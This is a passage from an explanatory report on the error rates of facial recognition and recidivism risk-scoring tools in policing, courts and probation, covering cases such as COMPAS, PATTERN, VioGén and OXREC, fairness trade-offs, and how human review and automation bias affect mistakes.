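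Some alerts may also have no clear outcome. Police reported 122 arrests, 146 contacts with registered sex offenders and 10 welfare checks. If each came from a different alert, these and the nine errors account for 287 of the 292 alerts. That leaves five unexplained, so at most 4.8% were wrong. But the force did not say how many arrests followed directly from an alert. If some arrests did not, or if one alert led to both a contact and an arrest, more than five alerts are unexplained.

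Commissioner Col Blanch said that none of the nine people was arrested and none complained, though each false alert led to an interaction with police. Such an interaction does much less harm than a night in a cell. The small risk of a false alert applies to each scan, so somebody who walks past the cameras every working day faces a higher total risk than somebody who visits once.

Neither false-alert rate measures how many wanted people the cameras missed. At the Perth Royal Show, cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,700 across the whole trial. Fewer people on the watchlist may have gone to the show, or the software may have missed more of them in a dense crowd. A police force can measure misses by adding volunteers to the watchlist and counting how many walk past the cameras without triggering an alert.

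### Error rates by demographic group

A face-matching algorithm can have a low average error rate but a much higher rate for some people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that many produced more false matches for some groups than for others. The rates can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. CaraComp, which sells such software, also reports this in *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026). Some algorithms from Chinese developers did not have the usual high rate for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training pictures explains part of the gap.

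Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that searches the Police National Database. Its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2025) measured how often a search returned somebody when the person in the picture was not in the collection. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) quotes the 9.9% in an article about London officers' use of face matching on phones, but that rate may not apply to other software or other thresholds.

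What these rates mean for precision depends on how often the culprit is in the database. Assume that the software finds 90% of the culprits who are in it, whatever their group, and that it can return a wrong person only when the culprit is absent:

| Share of culprits in the database | Precision for white people | Precision for Black women |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 99.9% | 86% |
| 5% | 99% | 32% |

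The same search could therefore give investigators a lead that is nearly certain for one suspect and probably wrong for another. These figures describe the software's output before an operator checks it, and street-camera images are often worse than laboratory ones.

A higher threshold reduces the bias but also returns fewer possible matches. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the change after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. Nobody can say how much the higher threshold hindered investigations without knowing how many of the lost matches were correct.

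Live scanning did better in NPL's tests. In 2023 the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups in the Metropolitan Police's software at a threshold of 0.6, although lower settings produced more false matches for Black people. In the field, eight of London's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 concerned Black people. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant. If half of the faces scanned belonged to Black people, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, but chance would be a poor explanation if the proportion was much lower.

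Essex's overall figure was good, but a single false alert could not show whether the software was wrong more often about one group. The force later paused its live scanning after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The Western Australian summary gives no breakdown by group.

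Face matching could harm some groups more than others even if its error rates were equal, because police check some groups more often. In 2025 ethnic minority people made up 24% of the people South Wales officers chose for face checks but about 7% of the area's population, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026). They were therefore checked about four times as often per head as other residents, so equally accurate software would produce about four times as many wrong matches per head among them.

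### What inspectors found about photo searches

Police responded to the NPL results by pointing to the people who check each match. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, a British government summary of the tests, says police are confident that their training and procedures protect the public from the bias. According to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMICFRS) to examine whether the bias had affected anyone.

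The inspectorate's report, published in November 2026, gives reason to doubt that confidence. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's account, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some did not always make enough further enquiries before acting on one. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action.

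Inspectors also found that users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Forces had kept some custody photos that they should have deleted, so a person in one of those photos can become a suspect because he resembles someone else.

Ben Russell, the facial recognition lead for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that police remain committed to using the searches ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the searches' potential. Neither his reply nor the findings that Bot Mutiny quotes give the number of people wrongly identified. "A small number of cases" may mean that such mistakes are rare, or that few left enough evidence for inspectors to find them.

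*ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the data regulator's audits of five police forces also found weaker compliance for photo searches than for live scanning. Yet photo searches carry the greater risk. A wrong live alert usually ends when the person shows identification, but a wrong photo match can send officers to somebody's home weeks after a crime.

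### Wrongful arrests after a match

By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a face match. In a case publicised later, police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville ran a face search, and the software rated Robert Dillon a 93% match. Officers arrested him in August 2024 in Fort Myers, on the other side of the state, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

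The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the culprit. In a database of millions of faces, several strangers may score that high against a poor picture, and if the culprit's photo is not in the database, every match is wrong.

New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure in 2025. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and that his phone's location placed him miles away. In both his case and Dillon's, a witness picked out the suspect's photo after the software had suggested him. Such an identification is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit. Williams's height or phone location would have been independent evidence.

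Guariglia (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands even if it is fully accurate. Better error rates would not answer that objection, which concerns surveillance as well as mistakes. They would be relevant to the narrower claim that careless officers, not the software, caused the wrongful arrests. Both contributed in these cases, since the software returned a lookalike and the officers did not rule him out.

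### Why nobody knows the error rate of photo searches

Eight known wrongful arrests are not enough to calculate an error rate, because the number of searches behind them and the number of mistakes that never became public are unknown. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports 291,341 searches by UK police, but that total does not show how many returned the right person.

The error rate for a face search depends on what counts as an error, which is not obvious. If the culprit is third on a list of twenty similar faces, the software has found him but has also suggested 19 innocent people. Whether this causes harm depends on whether the operator discards all 19 or picks the first face.

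Outcomes are also missing for most searches. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, or 2%. In the other 98%, the person in the picture may not have been in the collection, but the software may also have missed many culprits who were. Some of the 81 leads may have been wrong too, since investigators still had to check each one.

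The cases that do reach a conclusion are a poor sample. Police may clear a suspect with a good alibi after one phone call, leaving no record of the wrong match. An innocent person who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence is recorded as a correct match. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the Guardian that police do not log their searches, so people could become suspects without learning why. Defendants cannot challenge a search they do not know about.

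Police could measure part of face recognition's error rate with solved cases in which DNA or other evidence identified the culprit without a face search. They would run the original pictures through the software and count how often it returned the right person. They would then remove that person's photos from the collection and repeat the searches. Every match in the second run would be wrong, so the share of searches that returned a match would be the rate at which the software returns an innocent person when the culprit is not in the collection.

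## Risk scores in courts, prisons and probation

Like crime forecasts, risk scores can be checked only against later events, usually arrests over the next two or three years.

### How developers build and test a score

OXREC, a tool from the University of Oxford that Dutch probation services used from 2018, is a typical risk-scoring tool. Its developers used the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners to fit a statistical model that gives each fact about a person a weight. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), drug abuse adds 0.4117 to the total for violent reoffending and being a woman subtracts 1.364. The weights are logarithms, so drug abuse multiplies the estimated rate of violent reoffending by about 1.5, and being a woman divides it by about 4.

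OXREC uses a formula to turn the total into a percentage. For offences of any kind, it labels a risk below 30% as low, 30% to 50% as medium, and above 50% as high. Other tools, such as the Public Safety Assessment, use whole-number points that staff can add up by hand.

Testers validate a score by calculating it for a second group of people and comparing it with what those people later did. They usually report an AUC, which for court and prison tools is often near 0.7. Suppose 30% of defendants reoffend and a tool has an AUC of 0.70. If the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders follow bell curves of equal width, a well-calibrated tool would give the typical future reoffender a risk of about 36% and the typical non-reoffender about 25%. A judge who sees "36%" therefore learns little about whether the defendant will reoffend. Extreme scores are more informative. About 60% of the highest-scoring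 tenth of defendants would reoffend, but that group would include only a fifth of all reoffenders.

### COMPAS in Broward County

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS, a tool developed by a company then called Northpointe, and described the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. Their main error tables cover 7,214 of these. They checked whether each person was arrested again within two years, not counting traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

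COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high", and ProPublica counted both as flags.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not. When the reporters counted only "high" scores as flags, both false positive rates fell, but the ratio grew to about three to one (16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants).

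The violence score was much less precise. It flagged 1,986 people, of whom 389 (20%) committed a recorded violent offence within two years, compared with 11% of everyone in the sample. Pollanen's 47% precision, calculated from Broward data, is higher because it includes only "high" scores and comes from a selection of cases in which violent reoffending was more common.

Northpointe's researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016), replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* that the scores were equally predictive for both groups, because flagged Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend and the scores ranked people about equally well within each group. ProPublica's data support this. The share of flagged defendants who reoffended was four percentage points higher for Black defendants, and the measure of how well the scores ranked people was 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3%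 for Black defendants.

The scores were less consistent between the sexes. Over two years, 61% of men rated high risk reoffended, compared with 48% of women with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate scale for women, but Broward County did not use it.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also describes a mistake in ProPublica's data. The reporters removed people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept those who had. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. At 36%, with the same false positive and miss rates, the general score's precision would be about 52% instead of 61%. The mistake has little effect on the racial gap in false positive rates, because those rates are calculated only among people who did not reoffend.

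### Why the two sides could both be right

ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared precision. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalise both measures without missing a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other.

Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people. It has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in both groups, but 50% of group A reoffends, compared with 30% of group B.

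| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Right flags (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 180 |
| All flags, at a precision of 60% | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool makes more right flags there. At equal precision, more right flags also mean more wrong ones, and these fall on a smaller number of people who do not reoffend. Chouldechova (2017) derived the general rule in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate, *p* for precision and *f* for the false positive rate:

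*f* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (1 − *m*)

If the share of flags that are right (*p*) and the miss rate (*m*) are the same in both groups but the base rate (*b*) is not, the false positive rate (*f*) must differ, unless every flag is right or the tool catches nobody.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores without a threshold. If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, *b*. Let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do not. Then *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y* = *b*, which gives *y* = (1 − *x*) × *b* / (1 − *b*). Two groups with different base rates can have the same *x* and the same *y* only if prediction is perfect, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. If reoffenders in both example groups have an average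 score of 60%, non-reoffenders average 40% in group A and 17% in group B.

The rule accounts for much of the gap in Broward County. If COMPAS's overall precision and miss rate had applied to both racial groups, its false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because the groups' base rates differed. The actual gap was wider, at 45% against 23%, mainly because the tool missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

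A court could choose to equalise false positive rates instead. To lower group A's rate to 17% while keeping precision at 60%, the tool could flag only about 214 people in that group and would miss 74% of the group's reoffenders. If the tool kept the miss rate at 40%, its precision in group A would have to rise to 78%, so a flag would mean a higher risk in group A than in group B.

Northpointe's measure suits a judge who wants a flag to indicate the same chance of reoffending for everyone. ProPublica's is closer to the concern of a defendant who would not reoffend but could be flagged anyway. Which measure should take priority cannot be settled mathematically. The mathematics also treats the base rates as given, although they are rates of arrest and may partly reflect where police patrol. It does show that unequal false positive rates alone do not prove that a score overstates one group's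 risk.

### COMPAS against people with no training

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, asked 400 people recruited online to predict reoffending by 1,000 of the Broward defendants. Each participant read 50 short descriptions that gave a defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, but not race. Individual participants were right 62% of the time on average. The majority view of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a difference that could be due to chance. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions also did about as well as COMPAS.

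The participants' majority view had a false positive rate of 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, even though nobody had told them the defendants' race. Under the rule above, any fairly accurate prediction based on criminal records should produce such a gap.

The study is good evidence that COMPAS's long questionnaire added little accuracy, but weaker evidence that people predict as well as algorithms in general, because participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and found that people did considerably worse than the algorithms when they received no such feedback and the outcome was uncommon.

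*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to reconstruct parts of the COMPAS formula from public data and concluded that scores may often be miscomputed. It also disputed some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains. If staff enter the wrong criminal history, even a perfect formula will give the wrong score, and a validation study will count the result as a prediction error unless someone compares the inputs with the original records.

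### The violence flag in the Public Safety Assessment

A foundation now called Arnold Ventures funded the Public Safety Assessment, which produces two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A violent current charge adds two points towards the flag, or three if the defendant is 20 or younger. A pending charge and a previous conviction add one point each, and earlier violent convictions add one or two. A defendant with at least four points gets the flag.

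The flag is usually wrong as a prediction of violence, since in Barabas and colleagues' figures police arrested only 8% of flagged people for violence, against 2% of the others. The case for using it is that flagged people are four times as likely to be arrested for violence, which can help a judge decide which defendants need close supervision. Suppose the tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 released defendants. At these rates, police would arrest 80 of the flagged defendants for violence and 180 of the other 9,000, so a tenth of the defendants would account for 31% of the violent arrests. If a court has enough staff to supervise 1,000 people closely, choosing the flagged ones would be much better than choosing at random.

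The argument is less convincing for detention. Jailing all 1,000 would prevent those 80 arrests but would also jail 920 people whom police would not have arrested for violence. Whether that is justified depends on the 8% rate. The relative risk would still be fourfold if the two rates were 0.8% and 0.2%, so a judge needs the actual rates as well as the ratio. Both rates come only from released defendants.

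### Four ways for a deployed score to go wrong

Reviews of scores in daily use have found several kinds of error, which need different remedies:

- Prediction error remains even when the formula and the facts are correct, because people with the same record behave differently.
- Entry and coding errors occur when staff record a fact wrongly or programmers copy the formula wrongly.
- Old weights describe people from an earlier period, whose behaviour and policing may have been different.
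- Transfer error arises when an agency applies a score to a new country or group.

An AUC from a validation study can reflect all of these or only the first, depending on whether the testers used the scores that staff saw.

### PATTERN in US federal prisons

PATTERN estimates how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend after release. For each sex, it has one formula for offences of any kind and another for violent offences. A prisoner must have a minimum or low rating on both to count as lower risk. Lower-risk prisoners can earn 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of approved programmes, while others can earn 10.

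The law requires the Justice Department to revalidate the tool every year. National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for version 1.3. National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested that version on 40,293 people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The reviewers were two outside researchers under contract to the department. They found AUCs of 0.745 to 0.776 for the last assessment before release, close to the earlier figures. Their other results over three years, with a medium or high rating counted as a flag, were:

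| | Base rate | Precision | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any offence | 47% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Men, violence | 19% | 32% | 38% | 22% |
| Women, any offence | 31% | 61% | 11% | 64% |
| Women, violence | 5.5% | 18% | 7% | 76% |

Error rates differed widely among the four groups, although their AUCs were similar. The violence formula flagged 16,018 men, and about 10,900 of them had no arrest for violence in the three years after release. It wrongly flagged few women but missed three-quarters of those whom police later arrested for violence.

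AUCs were also lower at the first assessment (0.709 to 0.748). Prisoners can earn credits throughout their sentence, so the accuracy of their early scores matters as well as that of their last.

These are good results for a risk score, but they are not quite a field error rate. The department first released PATTERN in July 2019, after most of these people had left prison, so the reviewers calculated the scores retrospectively from prison records. Their test can show whether the formula works but not whether staff apply it correctly. The reviewers did notice that the prison service counts people on a waiting list for a high-school equivalency course as taking part in it, while the formula's developers did not.

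Early versions of the tool had more serious errors of this kind. A review published in January 2021 found discrepancies in how the developers had scored, coded and specified the risk factors. The department first corrected scoring typos without recalculating the weights, then rebuilt the tool as version 1.3 and adopted it in April 2022. The US broadcaster NPR reported that about 14,000 prisoners were in the wrong risk category (*Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners*, WUNC, 2022).

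The new version of PATTERN still had a racial bias. At the same score for general reoffending, Black, Hispanic and Asian people were less likely to reoffend than white people, so PATTERN overstated their risk by comparison. This is a failure of calibration. Different base rates force unequal false positive rates, but they do not make miscalibration unavoidable. Including race in the formula would be one remedy, but the department said that could raise legal problems. It moved the thresholds instead, which reduced the effect on ratings but did not correct the overprediction. In 2023 the prison service also began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on replacing arrests with convictions as the outcome PATTERN predicts, which might remove part of the bias.

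Aamra Ahmad of the American Civil Liberties Union told NPR that no technical fix could make such a tool fair and that the department should suspend it. Melissa Hamilton, a law professor who studies risk scores, thought it might be worth saving because the alternative was the gut instinct of people with their own biases.

### VioGén and RisCanvi in Spain

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the resulting risk level determines how much protection she receives. López-Ossorio and colleagues (2016) reported an AUC of 0.71 over three months. Some of them worked for the Interior Ministry, which runs the system. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* calls VioGén's performance reasonable but notes critics'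 concern that few officers are trained in gender-based violence, which could lead to errors in the answers they record.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) cites later ministry figures showing that about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. These two levels made up 83% of 92,000 active cases. If the same rates apply to those cases, about 6,100 to 10,700 of the women would report further harm. The tool's miss rate would also depend on how many women with higher ratings came to harm, which these figures don't include.

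At least 247 women have been killed by a partner or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. AI Incident Database's *Incident 747* cites a review of 98 homicides in which 55 of the women had been rated negligible or low risk. If a rating of medium or higher counts as a flag, that is a miss rate of 56%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The score still had predictive value. If 83% of all women assessed had low or negligible ratings when these killings took place, those rated medium or higher were nearly four times as likely to be killed. Police gave these women more protection, so their underlying risk may have been higher still.

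Results here also depend on which outcomes a study counts. AlgorithmWatch describes a man who killed two girls, Nerea and Martina, in September 2018 after police had rated their mother's case low risk. A study that counted only new attacks on the woman would leave out the girls' deaths.

The ministry has not let outsiders test the system on its full records. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, in 2018 it did not approve a proposal for a free and confidential internal audit by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas' *Adversarial Audit of the VioGén System* (2024) therefore relied on interviews with survivors and on public data. The auditors identified 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had earlier reported abuse to the police. Because this sample includes only women who were killed, it can reveal misses but cannot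 show how often a low rating was right.

In 2025 the ministry introduced VioGén 2, which dropped the "negligible" level, so every woman with an active case receives at least a low rating. This may give more women some protection, but renaming the lowest level does not improve the ranking of cases by risk.

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate risks such as violent reoffending, and staff consider its estimates when deciding on leave and parole. In *Enhancing a recidivism prediction tool with machine learning*, Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo (2021) trained new models on RisCanvi's data. The models reached AUCs of 0.76 for violent reoffending and 0.73 for any reoffending, only slightly better than the existing formula. Most of the prediction error therefore seems to come from the limits of the available facts rather than from the formula. The researchers also found that the new models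 could easily introduce unequal errors between Spanish and foreign prisoners, or between young and old. Eticas audited RisCanvi from outside in 2024, using interviews and public data. It doubted that the ratings were reliable, but could not calculate a field error rate without individual prisoners' scores.

### OASys in England and Wales

Prison and probation staff in England and Wales complete an assessment called OASys, which combines statistical predictors with their own judgement. One of the predictors, OGRS3, mainly uses age, sex and criminal history, and its government developers reported an AUC of about 0.80. That is higher than for most scores in this section, but the comparison is not quite fair because a caseload that includes both first-time offenders and people with dozens of convictions is easier to rank than a group of prisoners with similar records.

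In a research compendium published in 2015, Ministry of Justice analysts reported that the predictors ranked white people more accurately than Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity people. After the analysts allowed for differences in risk profiles, the predictors were still less accurate for all minority ethnic groups on non-violent reoffending, and for Black and mixed-ethnicity people on violence. The ministry has since been developing a replacement for OASys.

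In 2023 the inspectorate of probation reviewed the case of Damien Bendall, who murdered a woman and three children in 2021 while serving a suspended sentence. It found that probation staff had rated his risk of serious harm too low and had not made proper enquiries about domestic abuse. That rating is a staff judgement within OASys, so the case is not evidence against the statistical predictors, although they also cannot use information that nobody has collected.

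### OXREC in Dutch probation

The Dutch inspectorate's January 2026 report on OXREC is unusually useful because the inspectors read the tool's code as well as its validation study. Probation staff used OXREC about 43,500 times a year when advising prosecutors and courts.

Before the probation services adopted OXREC, its developers ran a validation study on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The tool also greatly overestimated how many people would reoffend, so the developers multiplied every prediction by the same factor. This corrected the average prediction but could not improve the tool's ranking of people by risk.

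The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid attributes several of the tool's weaknesses to its old weights and its transfer to a new population. The weights still came from Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009, while the Dutch services also scored suspects and people who had never been in prison. Eleven of the 13 factors were defined differently. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, but Dutch staff also counted volunteering and caring for children. Two of the original factors were missing. The Dutch version treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, which lowered the scores of people who had such an illness. It also gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners.

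The inspectors then found mistakes in the software that no validation of the published formula could have revealed. The programmers had swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people, which made the estimated risks too low for detained people and too high for the others. They had also typed the weight for drug abuse in the general reoffending score as 0.512 instead of 0.571, a smaller error that lowered the estimated rate for drug users by about 6%. Both mistakes had been in the software since 2018.

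To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors ran the correct and faulty versions on all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers:

| Risk category | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The simulation gave every combination equal weight, however rare it was among actual cases, so the 21% of combinations with the wrong category for general reoffending does not measure the share of real people who received one. For example, the swap raised the scores of people who were not in detention, so if they made up most of the people staff assessed, overestimates could have been more common in practice than in the simulation. The inspectorate's press text, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), nevertheless says that the risk was wrong in about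 a quarter of recommendations.

The 21% comes from comparing the faulty program with the intended one, so it does not measure prediction error. If the intended program performed as it did in the Dutch validation, it would still rank about 32% of pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender in the wrong order. The inspectors also examined three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences and found no faults in how the programmers had copied the tools' formulas. But only one of the three had a Dutch validation, which used data from 1995 to 2002.

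The inspectors warned the probation services in July 2025. The government's reply, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), says that the services repaired the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026. The government told parliament, in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, that an earlier pause had not been considered feasible. The services intend to bring the tool back after a full check of the software and an investigation into whether two of its factors, income and neighbourhood, discriminate.

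The government regrets the errors but says nobody can now establish whether they changed the advice given to courts, because that advice always rested on a person's judgement. This is probably true of the advice, but the scores are easier to reconstruct if the services have kept the answers that staff entered. Running those answers through the correct formula would show the share of real cases put in the wrong category, which could replace the simulated figure of 21%. Comparing the scores that staff saw with later convictions would give an estimate of OXREC's field error rate.

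## Whether human review lowers the error rate

Users of these tools often answer criticism of an error rate by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The Israeli military says this about Lavender, British police about face searches and the Dutch government about OXREC. Human review may reduce errors, since a reviewer can stop a wrong flag before anyone acts on it. But the argument depends on how many wrong flags reviewers catch, and none of the three gave a figure for that in their replies.

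### The arithmetic of review

Suppose 10 of every 100 flags are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors approves 2 wrong flags, and one who catches 10% approves 9. Reviewers also reject some of the 90 right flags:

| Reviewer | Wrong flags approved | Right flags approved | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Rejects 80% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones | 2 | 81 | 98% |
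| Rejects 10% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones | 9 | 81 | 90% |
| Rejects 10% of wrong flags and 30% of right ones | 9 | 63 | 88% |

Human review raises precision, the share of flags that are correct, only if reviewers reject a larger share of the wrong flags than of the right ones. Rejecting 10% of each does no more for precision than discarding 10% of all flags at random. An agency that reports only how often its staff overrule the tool therefore hasn't shown that their review raises precision.

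Reviewing flags cannot reduce misses, because reviewers never see the cases the tool did not flag. Each correct flag they reject adds another miss.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong flag, and errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the tool raised no flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to favour one's own judgement over a tool's advice even when the tool is more reliable.

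Both deferring to automated systems and overriding them have contributed to deaths. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification helped cause two accidents that killed three people, and crews' habit of defaulting to the automated settings made the errors more dangerous. In 1988, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

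A review cited in the same paper found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied, presumably because they had less reason to stay alert. The share of errors that reviewers catch may therefore fall as a tool improves, so a catch rate measured on an old version may not apply to a new one.

### Experiments on identifying aircraft

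In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

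Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds, so participants switched in nearly half the rounds where they disagreed with it. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI.

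However, a switch is a mistake only if the first answer was right. The 23% therefore measures willingness to take advice, and includes cases in which the advice corrected an error. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the 5 practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

The 2026 comparison, *What is Human in Judgment?*, does separate right advice from wrong. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature against a guide, the results with an algorithm as adviser were:

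| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |

The cadets switched to wrong advice less than half as often. Some of the difference may come from skill at recognising aircraft rather than a better attitude to AI, because people who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The difference remained after controlling for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

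The paper also reports algorithm aversion in 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's, and concludes that people reject right advice much more often than they accept wrong advice. Those percentages look far too high. Cadets received right advice in roughly 260 rounds, and the paper counts 229 of these as aversion. If the cadets' first answers were as good as they were during practice, the advice would have contradicted them in only about 60 of those rounds. In most of the 229, the cadet probably already had the right answer and had nothing to change.

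Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The researchers see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the experiment varied the description independently of whether the advice was right, so the description was no guide to correctness. In real use, a claimed accuracy figure serves the same purpose as that description, so an inflated figure could mislead reviewers who take evidence of testing seriously.

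The experiment has other limits. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed it, and they did so three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. It could not measure errors of omission, and nobody's life depended on the answers.

### Advice about rare outcomes

Reviewers may also misjudge how often a flag is right. Base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is, affects even doctors. They often mistake the share of cancers that a scan detects for the chance that a flagged patient has cancer. A police reviewer who makes the same mistake will expect most flags to be right and may check less carefully for errors.

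*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) studied how this tendency interacts with a biased tool. The researchers asked 46 people in the UK to diagnose colds, influenza or dengue fever from lists of symptoms, first alone and then with a tool's advice. Each person judged 60 cases with a tool trained on equal numbers of each disease and 60 with a tool trained mostly on dengue. The researchers told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, and chose cases on which each tool was right half the time.

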